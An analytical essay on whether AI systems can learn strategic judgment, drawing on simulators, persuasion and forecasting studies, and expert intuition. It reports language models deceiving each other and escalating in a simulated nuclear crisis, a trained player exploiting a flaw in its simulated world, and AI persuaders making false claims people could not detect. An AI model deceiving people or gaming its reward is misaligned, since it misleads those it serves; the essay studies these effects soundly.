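The two main ways to simulate other people are with fixed rules and with language models. In Fan and colleagues' simulator, fixed rules determine each supplier's prices, concessions and refusals, and a language model only puts them into words. This makes the results reproducible, but the suppliers can't be won over by an argument the designers didn't anticipate. In Vending-Bench, language models play the suppliers, so they can respond to anything. Fan and colleagues object that such suppliers respond erratically and are open to manipulation.

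Language models often play every side in simulated international crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a study published by Kenneth Payne of King's College London in February 2026, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in 21 games. The models tried to deceive each other and reasoned about what the other side believed. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and no model chose to give way or withdraw, even under acute pressure. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no fixed end, but escalated sharply when there was a deadline.

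These games show how three models behave against one another, but they provide little evidence about whether the same moves would work on a government. A system trained in such a simulator would learn that opponents never back down, but the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba in 1962. The effect of the deadline is another reason for caution, because a detail the designer might have chosen for convenience changed how one model behaved.

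Researchers can check a simulated crisis by having people play it too. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with more than 200 national security experts in a fictional confrontation between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. The comparison is also imperfect because experts in a game aren't risking a war.

Researchers can test simulated voters and customers more directly because survey answers are plentiful. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered a long social survey as each person. The participants took the same survey twice, two weeks apart, because people's answers vary. The model matched their answers 85% as accurately as they matched their own.

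Predicting how people will answer a survey question is easier than predicting how a message or policy will change their answers. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict how the treatments in 70 survey experiments on large American samples would shift people's answers. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. The correlation was just as high for experiments that were unpublished when the model was trained, so memorization alone doesn't explain it. However, GPT-4 tended to exaggerate the size of the effects.

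This is good evidence that a simulated public can help choose between familiar kinds of message. But survey experiments measure what people say alone, minutes after reading something, when their answers have no consequences for them. A party in coalition needs to know how voters will behave after two years of news coverage, arguments with friends and attacks by rivals. The tests also used treatments that social scientists had designed for their own purposes. A learner rewarded according to the simulator's predictions would tend to pick the messages on which those predictions are most wrong.

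### How a small error reverses the best strategy

Suppose the party leader has joined the government and is considering two ways of dealing with her partner over the 48 months of the term. If she cooperates quietly, her party gains 1 point of influence a month, or 48 in total. If she threatens to quit every month, she gains 1.5 points for each month that the coalition survives, but each threat carries a probability p that the partner will end the coalition, after which she gains nothing. Her expected total is

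1.5 × [(1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)⁴⁸]

In the simulator, the partner walks out after 1% of threats. Threatening then gives the leader a total of 56.8, so a system trained there learns to threaten. If real partners walk out after 3% of threats, the total is only 37.3, and the leader would do much better by cooperating. The best strategy changes when the walkout rate passes about 1.8%.

The simulated partner stays 99% of the time and the real one 97% of the time, so the simulator would look excellent in any ordinary test of accuracy. Reliably detecting this error of two percentage points would take about 290 real threats. The error matters because the strategy repeats the same gamble 48 times, and long-range plans usually depend on many such responses.

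A developer who doesn't know the true walkout rate could train the system on several simulators with different assumptions. If half of them used 1% and half used 3%, constant threats would average 47 points and cooperation 48, so the system would learn to cooperate. Engineers use a similar method to prepare robots for real conditions. The method protects against errors the developer has anticipated, such as a wrong walkout rate. It wouldn't help if the real danger were secret talks between the partner and another party, and no simulator included that possibility.

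The learner in this example finds the error by chance, but training can also steer a learner toward errors. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed this in *World Models* (2018). They trained a neural network to imitate part of the video game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs, and then trained a player only inside the imitation. The player discovered a way of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from firing. It survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the imitation but only 193 in the real game, fewer than the 210 of a player that moved at random.

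Making the imitation more random, so that no trick worked dependably, largely solved the problem. Survival in the imitation fell to 918 steps, while survival in the real game rose to 1,092. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the right amount of randomness because they could test against the real game. A negotiator trained against language models would pose the same danger, since it might learn phrases that make a simulated supplier cut its price but would seem absurd to a human supplier. Sending the phrases to some real suppliers would easily catch this, but catching an equivalent trick in a simulated election might take a real election.

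### What simulators copy and what they assume

| Simulator | What the designer can write down | How the other side reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy, as Cicero practised it | The map, the armies and simultaneous moves | Copies of the system, kept close to human play |
| Back Bay Battery | Budgets, technologies and customers' priorities | News and price pressure scripted by the designers |
| E-Commerce Bench | Stock, cash, fees and hidden costs | Fixed rules for customers and suppliers |
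| Vending-Bench 2 | Cash, deliveries and daily fees | Suppliers played by language models |
| Payne's nuclear crisis | The order of play and the available moves | Another language model |

Simulators reproduce rules, limited resources and hidden information well, so practising in them should teach a system a useful part of strategy, such as keeping enough cash for a bad month or planning around what a rival may be concealing. The right-hand column contains assumptions, though some have more support than others. A platform's records of how shoppers responded to thousands of past price changes can be a sound basis for predicting their response to the next ordinary one, but there are no records of how they would respond to a new kind of shop, or how a parliament would use powers it has never had. A designer has to supply a theory for these cases, and the system's practice will confirm that theory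 even if it is wrong.

A simulator can be corrected as real results come in, but *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* gives a reason to expect the corrections to stop too early. The paper presents a mathematical model of an industry in which every company lets an AI agent choose its business model. Each agent forecasts how the available options would perform, adopts the one that looks best and learns only from the results of what it adopts. Eventually the agents' forecasts become almost perfect for everything that actually happens, and each agent's choice is the best one according to its own forecasts, even though better options can remain untried forever.

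Suppose one option would earn 5 and another 8, but the agent believes the second would earn 4. It keeps choosing the first, earns 5 as predicted and never discovers its mistake. A simulator corrected only with the results of its own advice could get stuck in the same way. It could be accurate about every strategy its users follow while still being wrong about the ones it taught them to avoid. To expose the error, somebody would have to try an option the simulator rates as inferior. The paper finds that managers have little reason to do this when profits are already good.

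## Which parts of strategy can be checked, and how soon

Strategic judgment covers many tasks, and the feedback on some is almost as good as the feedback on computer code. Suppose the party leader has stayed out of the coalition and wants to win a majority at the next election, four years away. Polls suggest her party would win 140 of the 300 seats in parliament. She has to work out what voters think and what rival parties will do, test messages, bargain with smaller parties, divide money and staff among the districts, and make sure people do what they agreed to. She also has to win the trust of allies, time the moves she can't reverse, judge which past campaigns hers resembles, and notice if she is trying to solve the wrong problem. Before all of this, she has to decide whether a majority is the right goal.

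The table lists the feedback available on each task. The waiting times and numbers of cases are rough estimates for one party in a medium-sized country.

| Task | What someone can check | After how long | Cases | What confounds or distorts it | Is the early signal valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the situation | Estimates of opinion, against later surveys | Days to weeks | Thousands | Errors that all polls share | Mostly |
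| Predicting rivals | Forecasts of their votes and announcements | Weeks to months | Hundreds | Rivals react to the party | Yes, over a few months |
| Testing messages | Change in attitude in a randomized trial | Minutes to days | Thousands | Little, if chance decides who sees what | Partly, because effects fade |
| Bargaining | The terms of the deal | Days to months | Many small deals, few large ones | How badly each side needs a deal | For the terms, but not for later cooperation |
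| Allocating money and staff | Votes in districts chosen at random for extra help | One election | Hundreds of districts | Rivals' spending | Partly |
| Keeping to the plan | Tasks finished on time | Days | Hundreds | Easy targets | Only if the plan is good |
| Building trust and coalitions | Whether allies keep costly promises | Years | A handful | Allies' own interests | Weakly |
| Timing irreversible moves | What followed the chosen moment | Months to years | One or two | The events that prompted the move | Hardly |
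| Finding apt analogies | Answers to puzzles with a known solution | Minutes | Thousands of puzzles, few real precedents | Superficial likeness and hindsight | Unknown |
| Reframing the problem | Whether the new approach works | Years, if anyone tries it | Very few | Everything else that changes with it | Weakly |
| Choosing the goal | Whether the goal is feasible and consistent with others | No outcome settles it | None | Does not apply | There is nothing to predict |

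The speed of feedback alone is a poor guide to what a system could learn from it. The leader can check within days whether local branches are following the plan, but that doesn't show whether the plan is good. Messages are a better test of how much quick feedback can teach, because campaigns and researchers have run hundreds of randomized trials of them.

### Testing messages

A campaign can compare advertisements by showing them to randomly chosen people and asking for their views afterwards. If answers on a 100-point scale vary by 30 points from person to person, the campaign needs about 3,500 people per advertisement to detect a 2-point difference between the effects of two advertisements. A well-funded campaign can recruit that many people online within days.

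*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses the complete archive of 146 experiments on political advertisements that American campaigns ran on one testing platform in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. The differences in how well the advertisements persuaded people were small but big enough to matter. Common theories of what makes an advertisement persuasive were of limited help in predicting which would do best, and their usefulness varied with the context. An experienced consultant's opinion is therefore a poor substitute for a test. Test results are useful for training because they supply knowledge that a system would struggle to get from reading about campaigns.

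These tests measure attitudes in a survey, but the party needs votes. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments in which American campaigns sent mail, phoned, canvassed or advertised to some voters and not to others, then ran nine more with a national canvassing organization. In both sets, the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero.

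When campaigns contacted people many months before an election and researchers asked for their views straight afterwards, the contact often seemed to work. The effect faded before election day, and the same kind of contact close to the election usually had no effect even at first. Kalla and Broockman argue that voters eventually hear all the arguments they care to remember and fall back on their party loyalties. A system trained on immediate reactions could therefore become very good at changing people's minds months before an election without winning any votes.

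Contact did persuade people in primaries and in votes on single policies, where voters can't rely on party labels. Campaigns could also sometimes find unusually persuadable groups by experimenting early. The canvassing organization did this in several states and moved its resources to the groups that responded. According to Kalla and Broockman's shorter summary of the research, these groups stayed persuadable until election day. The early results were useful because someone had checked that they lasted. In one state, the method produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition.

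### AI against expert persuaders

A conversation lets a persuader adapt to the other person, and its effect can still be measured within minutes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a randomly assigned partner, either a person or an AI system, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

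| Persuader | Shift compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 of 56) | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

The debaters chose the issues, had an average of eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. No individual human persuader in the first two studies had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. In a separate study, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

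The AI systems' advantage came mainly from volume. They wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and restricted AI made about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion well across all the groups.

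Coaching gave the debaters a score for each attempt, which strategists usually lack. Over two four-hour sessions, they reread their earlier conversations alongside the resulting change in attitude, and could see what the AI would have written at any point. They then made 54% more claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be chance. None of them could type as fast as a machine, and each had only about 20 scored conversations to learn from, whereas a developer could score millions. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the study, withholds most of the transcripts, partly because someone could use them and their scores to train persuasive AI.

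It is less clear whether that training would win elections. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 of the participants rated the policies again. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. AI still led, but by only 1.5 points. Detecting an effect of 1.9 points takes about 46 times as many conversations as detecting one of 12.9, so learning from the later, more relevant result requires much more data as well as a longer wait. In the donation study, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision four and a half months later.

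The experiment was also easier than a general election in some ways. Participants discussed single policies with one persuader at a time, so no rival could reply. A reward for changing attitudes would do little to make a system accurate, because the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false.

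### Money, bargains and deadlines

Reading public opinion and predicting what rivals will do are forecasting tasks, and the best AI systems can already forecast a few months ahead about as well as the best people. Decisions about where to put money and staff are harder to check, because the leader has to know what those resources would have achieved elsewhere. Kalla and Broockman point out that their evidence doesn't show how a campaign should divide its spending between registering voters, persuading them and getting them to the polls.

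She could test part of this in a single election by sending extra canvassers to 100 of 200 similar districts, chosen at random. A national swing affects both halves equally, so it cancels out. If results in individual districts vary by 3 points around the national swing, the test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 1.2 points. An effect that size could decide close districts, but smaller ones would probably go unnoticed, and she would have to wait four years to repeat the test.

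Bargaining is easy to score in an exercise. Suppose a small party will support the leader's bill in return for £200 million of local spending, and she is willing to pay up to £500 million. If a system gets the deal for £250 million, it has won £250 million of the £300 million at stake, or 83%. A developer can set the two limits secretly and score thousands of such deals. In real talks, the leader may never learn that the other side would have accepted £200 million. The score also leaves out the risk that a partner who later discovers how little it got will ask for far more next time, or refuse to deal with her at all.

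Keeping to a plan seems the easiest task to train, because software can record whether a branch opened its office by June or stayed within its budget. Scores based on these records reward persistence, which AI agents running simulated businesses have often lacked. But they also penalize a manager who stops work on an office after realizing it is in the wrong town. The records don't show why the manager stopped, so somebody has to evaluate the reason to tell good judgment from poor discipline.

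### Finding the right precedent

Leaders with few cases of their own often reason from other people's, and it can be hard to choose the right one. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* (Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam, 2026) gives the example of a drone manufacturer that wants to charge by the flight hour. Rolls-Royce is a better precedent for it than razors and blades, because Rolls-Royce charges for the hours its jet engines run and remains responsible for maintaining them. A razor company also sells something durable and then collects regular payments, but it makes its money on the blades, while the drone company would have to pay for maintenance itself.

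To test this skill, the researchers gave 199 business students and eight language models two stories and then a business problem. The solution in one story was to split a beam of radiation into weaker beams that met at their target. The same idea was the key to a problem about getting supplies to a factory in a city. The other story, about dolphins, illustrated survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that remain visible. Survivorship bias was the key to a problem about a staff training programme. Each problem therefore had one useful story and one misleading one. In some attempts, the researchers hinted that a story might help but didn't say which.

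With the hint, the models found nearly every valid analogy, while the students found 20% to 40% of them. The analogies the students used were right 70% to 75% of the time, and most models accepted false analogies more often than the students did. The models that reason step by step before answering came close to the students on this measure. These models also solved 60% to 80% of the problems, compared with 10% to 30% for the students. Without the hint, one model found every valid analogy, while people and the other models missed almost all of them.

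The reasoning models' mistakes were often plausible. Some concluded from the story about splitting a beam that the company should give each department its own training programme. That is sensible advice, but the company's actual problem was that it had learned from a biased sample.

Accepting false analogies does more harm as the number of candidates grows. Suppose the leader's staff search 50 past campaigns, of which two are truly similar to hers. A system that recognizes both but also accepts 20% of the others will present about 12 precedents, and only one in six will be sound. The experiment couldn't show this effect because it offered only two stories to choose from. Its models date from 2023 to 2025 and its human participants were students, so neither group represents the best available today.

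A developer could write thousands of these puzzles and score the answers in seconds. The answers can be checked because the puzzle's writer decides in advance which story fits, whereas historians may still disagree decades later about whether a real precedent fit. The score also has to be chosen carefully. One of the models got 80% to 100% on overall accuracy without using a single analogy correctly, because it got credit for every false analogy it didn't use.

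### Trust, timing and moves that happen once

Most evidence about whether an ally is trustworthy comes from occasions when it has little to gain by breaking a promise. Suppose the leader thinks a small party is equally likely to be reliable or opportunistic. A reliable party keeps every promise, while an opportunistic one keeps 98% of its minor promises but breaks its word when it has a lot to gain. If the party keeps its first 50 minor promises, she should put the chance that it is reliable at only 73%. She will learn far more when it has a strong reason to betray her, but that may happen only once in four years, and by then she may depend on the party.

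She can't speed this up by experimenting. Breaking a few promises at random would show how allies react, but those allies would remember it in every later negotiation. The problem might be worse for an AI system with many copies, since a broken promise by one copy could make people distrust all of them. Practice against simulated allies avoids the damage, but the simulator's designer has already decided how much betrayal those allies will forgive.

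Timing is hard to check for a different reason. A leader who can make a move in any of 48 months sees the result of only the month she chooses. In the autumn of 2007, Gordon Brown, then Britain's new prime minister, considered calling an early election but decided against it, and he lost the next one in 2010. In April 2017 Theresa May, a later prime minister, called an early election with a lead of around 20 points in some polls, and lost her majority in June. Taken alone, Brown's case might suggest that leaders should go early and May's that they should wait, but neither shows what the other choice would have brought.

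A larger sample of early elections would be confounded, because leaders tend to call them when they expect to win. Polls give feedback sooner, but in 2017 they were a poor guide to the result two months later.

A one-off public commitment combines these difficulties. Before the 2010 election, candidates for Britain's Liberal Democrats signed a pledge to oppose any rise in university tuition fees. The party then joined a coalition that almost tripled the maximum fee, and in 2015 the party fell from 57 seats to 8. The broken pledge probably hurt it, but so did five years as the junior partner in a government that was cutting spending. This is a single case, its result took five years to arrive, and nobody can rerun it without the pledge. If a party makes commitments often enough for its leader to learn from their results, voters may stop believing them, which would change their effect.

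### Seeing a different problem

Sometimes the best move is to switch to a different problem. The leader may think she has to win over her rivals' supporters when she would gain more by getting her own to vote. Kalla and Broockman suggest that weak persuasion may help explain why American campaigns have shifted toward turning out their own supporters. If enough tests of smaller tasks fail, they can therefore reveal that the problem was badly chosen, but they don't show which of the many alternatives the leader should work on instead.

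Csaszar, Lee and their co-authors note that evidence on a strategy based on a new understanding of the problem may take years to arrive, or never arrive if nobody pursues the strategy. They propose measuring the reasoning more directly, for example by how many options a strategist considers, how new those options are and whether the causal story holds together. These measures are quick to score, but a new and coherent idea can still be wrong.

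History offers a partial test. In the debate that Chatterji and colleagues published, Felin describes language models that researchers at the University of Zurich trained on books and newspapers up to a fixed date, the earliest on text from before 1913. A developer could ask such a model how to approach a problem of its time and compare the answer with what later succeeded. This would reduce the advantage of hindsight, but history contains results only for ideas that people tried, so the comparison could not show whether an untried idea was good or bad.

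### Choosing the goal

Choosing a goal differs from the other tasks, which have a right answer of some kind, even if nobody ever finds out what it is. For example, an election in May either would or would not have gone better than one in October. But no election result can show whether the party should have aimed for a majority. It might have done more for its voters by staying small and bargaining over a single issue, or by helping to change the voting system. Comparing these goals means deciding how much each result is worth.

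A party leader can check some aspects of a goal by asking forecasters how likely she is to reach it, asking party members whether they want it, and finding out whether it conflicts with other commitments. An AI system trained on how often it reached its own goals would learn to choose easy ones, such as keeping the seats the party already holds. Its developer could instead score each goal by how much it serves a higher one, for example scoring a majority by how many of the party's laws it would pass, but someone would then have to judge how good those laws are, and at some point a person has to make a value judgment that no outcome has tested.

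This limits what training on outcomes can do, but it doesn't make AI worse than people, because human politicians have no such feedback either. It also means that a system can be very good at pursuing a goal without anyone having shown that it is good at choosing one. In the published debate, Hullman makes the related argument that people will still have to bring goals and values to formulating strategic problems.

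### When an organization would hand over a task

Csaszar, Lee and their co-authors expect organizations to let AI make strategic decisions first where performance is easiest to measure, even if the reasoning there isn't the deepest. In algorithmic trading, they note, competition quickly pushed companies to give machines control once a verified measure showed that the machines did better. They name four conditions that will determine how fast this happens in strategy, and the table applies these conditions to three of the party's tasks.

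| Condition | Choosing online advertisements | Bargaining with a small party | Choosing the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can score decisions credibly and repeatedly | Yes, within days | Only the terms of the deal | No |
| Mistakes are limited or reversible | Yes, with a spending cap | Partly, until both sides sign | Often not |
| People can state what a good result is without inviting gaming | Mostly | Partly, since goodwill also matters | No, because this is the decision itself |
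| Someone is responsible and can audit the system | Yes, if staff approve the advertisements | The leader, who has to defend the deal | The leader and the members |

They describe four levels of responsibility that an AI system might hold, comparable to those of an analyst, an associate who recommends options, a manager who makes routine decisions within fixed limits, and a chief executive. On this scale, the party could soon let a system manage its online advertising, but would do better to keep the system as an adviser in the negotiations.

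Training a system to do a task and delegating the task to it both require credible scores and a clear objective. Training also requires a way to practise, whereas delegation requires limits on the damage from real mistakes and somebody to take responsibility. For example, a developer could train a system to persuade people using millions of scored conversations, but a party might not risk letting it talk to voters unsupervised, because it could make false claims that the voters wouldn't notice. By contrast, a party can safely delegate news summaries to a system with no training on election results, because its staff can spot and correct errors.

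### Whether the parts add up

Suppose AI systems become excellent at every task the leader can check. Her message team finds that promising homeowners a property tax freeze would raise the party from 140 seats to 150. Her negotiators find that the party could also reach 150 through a pact with a small party, which wants a housing programme funded by property taxes in return. Each team has accurately measured its own proposal against the party's present position. If the gains added up, the party would win 160 seats, more than the 151 it needs.

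| | No pact | Pact |
|---|---|---|
| Present message | 140 seats | 150 seats |
| Tax-freeze message | 150 seats | 130 seats |

But when the party adopts both proposals, rivals point out that it has promised to spend money it has also promised not to raise. Homeowners stop believing in the freeze, the small party's supporters stop believing in the housing programme, and the party wins 130 seats. Every team does well on its own measure, but the plan leaves the party worse off than if it had done nothing.

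Separate tests can't detect this, because each changes only one part of the plan. A plan with ten choices, each with two options, has 1,024 possible versions. Testing each choice separately takes ten tests, and testing every pair takes another 45. Some pairs are easy to test. If the leader described the tax freeze and the pact in the same survey, she would probably see the problem within a week. She has no comparable test for how the pact would interact with an early election, or with an ally's doubts about her word.

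A message's effect also depends on how rivals respond. Kalla and Broockman explain that in their trials, opponents can't cancel out a campaign's message because they don't know which voters received it. This helps in measuring the message's effect, but everyone can see a national campaign. If the tax freeze starts to work, other parties can copy it and erase the gain that the trial correctly measured.

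When the parts of a strategy don't interfere with one another, getting better at each improves the whole. If a plan needs ten things to go right and each has a 90% chance, the plan succeeds 35% of the time. Raising each chance to 97% raises the plan's to 74%. Much of running a campaign is probably like this, which is a reason to expect real gains from training on the parts. But somebody has to notice which parts conflict. Aaron Chatterji of Duke University argues in the published debate that strategy has to align a company's finance, marketing, sales and operations, so it can't be the job of one department.

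The simulated online shops provide a little evidence on this. The model that made the most money was among the worst at avoiding fraud, so a score for fraud avoidance alone would have been a poor guide to the final result.

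## Learning strategy without scored outcomes

The most serious objection to the whole argument is the one Patel raised with Amodei, that human strategists have the same poor feedback. Poor feedback might therefore keep AI from perfect strategic judgment without making its judgment worse than people's. The objection's strength depends on how skilled those strategists are and whether they learned from something other than scored outcomes. If they learned from something else, P4, the premise that no other source supplies the skill, is false for people and perhaps for AI too.

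### Where experience teaches and where it misleads

In *Educating Intuition* (2001), the psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate and complete, from wicked ones, where it is missing or misleading. His best-known example is a physician in an early 20th-century New York hospital who was famous for spotting typhoid before symptoms appeared. He made the diagnosis by feeling patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which infected many of them, and they developed typhoid a week or two later. Each new case seemed to confirm his skill, so more experience could only make him more confident.

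Similarly, a political party that never campaigns in a region will win few votes there, and its strategists may take the result as proof that the region was hopeless.

Gary Klein had studied fire commanders whose quick decisions were often right, while Daniel Kahneman had studied confident experts whose predictions failed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must have stable links between signs the expert can notice and what happens next, and the expert must have learned those links through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether the intuition is right.

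A fire commander meets both conditions, since fires follow physical laws and he soon finds out whether the floor holds. Kahneman and Klein thought long-range political forecasting failed even the condition of stable links. But they thought warfare, like poker, has rules worth learning despite being very uncertain, because good moves reliably improve the odds. If strategy in general is like that, strategists mainly lack practice. That would be more hopeful for AI, because a system might make up for missing practice by learning from other people's cases, while no training can find links that don't exist.

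Kahneman and Klein also observed that professionals can be skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. A party leader with thirty years of committee experience may be very good at sensing when a colleague is about to give way but no better than a layperson at predicting the election after next, and she may feel equally sure of both judgments.

### How good the experts are

From the 1980s to the early 2000s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. More than half had doctorates. A typical question offered three possible outcomes, such as a country's government spending rising, falling or staying about the same, and the experts gave each a probability. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) analyses about 82,000 of these estimates.

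On average, the experts did little or no better than a rule that gave all three futures the same probability, and simple statistical models clearly beat them. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen. They were hardly more accurate within their speciality than outside it. They beat undergraduates who had read a short briefing, so their knowledge helped, but knowledge beyond about the level of an attentive newspaper reader did not make their forecasts more accurate.

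Many forecasters in Tetlock's earlier study also failed to learn when events proved them wrong, saying that they had almost been right or that only their timing was off. His later forecasting tournaments gave people regular scores, and a tutorial of about an hour improved accuracy by roughly 10% over a year. Some of what had looked like unpredictability in the earlier study therefore came from poor habits that people could correct.

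Tetlock asked expert commentators and advisers to forecast events, not to run a government. A sharper test would use a task that strategists do for a living. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, used a survey experiment with more than 23,000 respondents to measure how far each of 172 short written messages on 21 political issues changed people's views. They then asked about 1,500 people who work in politics, and more than 20,000 members of the public, to predict the effects.

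Political professionals and the public both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages persuade. The public expected the messages to have much larger effects than they did, but once the researchers allowed for this, the professionals were not meaningfully better. Long experience and expertise on the issue made little difference. AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* reports Kalla's conclusion that people who write persuasive messages for a living have "fairly poor intuitions" about which ones work.

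Professionals did better in another study. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages would affect Americans' willingness to wear masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, though all three groups overestimated the effects. The two studies may be compatible, because experts may have learned that messages usually have little effect without learning which message works best, and a campaign needs to know which one does.

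Practitioners rarely get feedback they can learn from. Hewitt and colleagues analysed an archive of advertising tests from 51 campaigns, which tested about 12 advertisements each on average. Testing 12 advertisements helps a campaign choose one, but 12 results are too few for anyone to learn a general theory of persuasion. A consultant who runs no tests sees only whether the candidate won.

Experts make many mistakes even in professions with better feedback. In the debate that Chatterji and colleagues published, Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School cites a German study in which experienced dental clinicians missed about half of the problems they were looking for. He argues that critics should compare AI with experts like these rather than with an ideal reasoner.

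This evidence lowers the standard that AI has to reach to match people, but it also confirms the reason for expecting AI to find strategy hard. The practitioners had worked for years, read widely and talked to colleagues, and on this task none of that had taken the place of scored attempts. If people are bad at a task because their feedback is bad, then bad feedback does prevent learning, as the argument claims.

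### What people learn from instead

Some people do seem to be good strategists, partly because humans evolved a social sense. Over thousands of generations, people who misjudged their allies and rivals probably left fewer descendants. Children then refine this sense with fairly good feedback, because a child who asks for something learns within seconds whether the request worked. The sense is better suited to a negotiation among six people in a room than to an electorate of twenty million, most of whom the leader will never meet.

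Apprentices learn from a teacher's opinion of their work instead of from its outcome. When a junior aide drafts a letter to the party's coalition partner, the chief of staff can cross out a line and explain that it will sound like a threat. The aide gets feedback in minutes instead of waiting to see whether the coalition collapses. Mari Sako of Oxford University argues that professional judgment rests partly on this kind of know-how, which comes from experience and is hard to write down. But apprentices also learn their teachers' mistakes, as the typhoid doctor's students would have if they had copied his habit of feeling tongues.

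Teams in armies, airlines and hospitals hold reviews after an event to go over what they intended, what happened and why. In 2013, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples from studies of such reviews and found that the reviews improved performance by about 25% on average. This gain is easiest to get when a team can try again soon, as soldiers can when they repeat an exercise the next week. But a cabinet that reviews its decision to call an early election may not face the same choice for a decade, and its members have reputations to protect.

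Finally, people read history. A leader who has never fought a war can read about a hundred of them.

All of these sources depend at least partly on outcomes. Natural selection, a mentor's advice and a history book all pass on lessons from what happened to others. Human strategists can manage with few results of their own because they start with many second-hand ones. P4 is therefore wrong if it means that a strategist must learn from her own scored attempts, though it may still be right if it means that second-hand lessons can't take a learner to a very high level.

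### What a language model gets from the written record

The first argument for learning strategy from the written record is its size. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a small model trained only on English text from before 1931, 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, patents, court cases and other material. Someone reading eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would need about 4,500 years to read it all, and today's leading models train on far more. A scholar of coalition government might know fifty cases well, while a language model is trained on almost every case described in print, along with the surrounding speeches, letters, memoirs and hostile reviews.

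The historical record includes the reasoning behind decisions as well as their outcomes. A win or a loss carries at most one bit of information, but a memoir may describe which options a cabinet considered, what its members believed about their rivals and which of those beliefs turned out to be false. A model can learn from such an account even if the decision failed through bad luck.

Models have already gained some strategic judgment from training on text alone. In a study by Csaszar and colleagues, investors liked business plans generated by GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, at least as much as entrepreneurs' own. Better models later ranked live Kickstarter projects more accurately than three trained investors did.

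The case against starts with who writes. Suppose a bold business plan works 20% of the time and a cautious one 30%. When a bold plan fails, the company usually disappears, and authors write about it only a tenth as often as they write about a success. When a cautious plan fails, the company survives, and authors cover the failure half as often as a success. In the written record, the bold plan will have a success rate of

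0.20 / (0.20 + 0.08) = 71%

and the cautious one

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35) = 46%.

If authors left out all failures equally often, the record would exaggerate both success rates but still rank the plans correctly. The ranking reverses because authors leave out some failures more often than others. A model trained on ten times as many such books will learn the wrong ranking more firmly. A developer could give more weight to sources that also list failures, such as bankruptcy registers and election returns, but these seldom include anyone's reasoning.

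Historical archives are selective in another way. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* reports psychologists' concern that elites wrote most of the surviving texts. This bias matters less for learning about strategy than about ordinary life, because elites also made most of the strategic decisions. But they had strong reasons to make those decisions look wiser than they were.

Explanations written after the outcome are a further problem. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34%. Those who were told that the British had won, but were asked to judge the odds from the description alone, put it at about 57%. Historians and memoirists nearly always know the outcome. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig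 and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about living witnesses, since later events may have shaped their memories and judgments. A model trained on such accounts will learn clear lessons from events that could easily have gone the other way, and this adds to the confounding in the underlying records. Letters, minutes and newspapers from before the outcome don't have this defect, and a developer can identify them by date.

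### Whether imitation stops at the authors' level

A model that learns to write what strategists write might become only as good as they are. McBride is more pessimistic in *Mean Articulation Machines*. Language models already favour what their sources repeat most often, and he argues that the usual methods of choosing the next word then discard most rare continuations. Common views are sometimes false, such as the belief that frightened ostriches bury their heads in the sand. On this account, a language model fluently gives a field's conventional advice but seldom proposes unusual plans, even the best ones.

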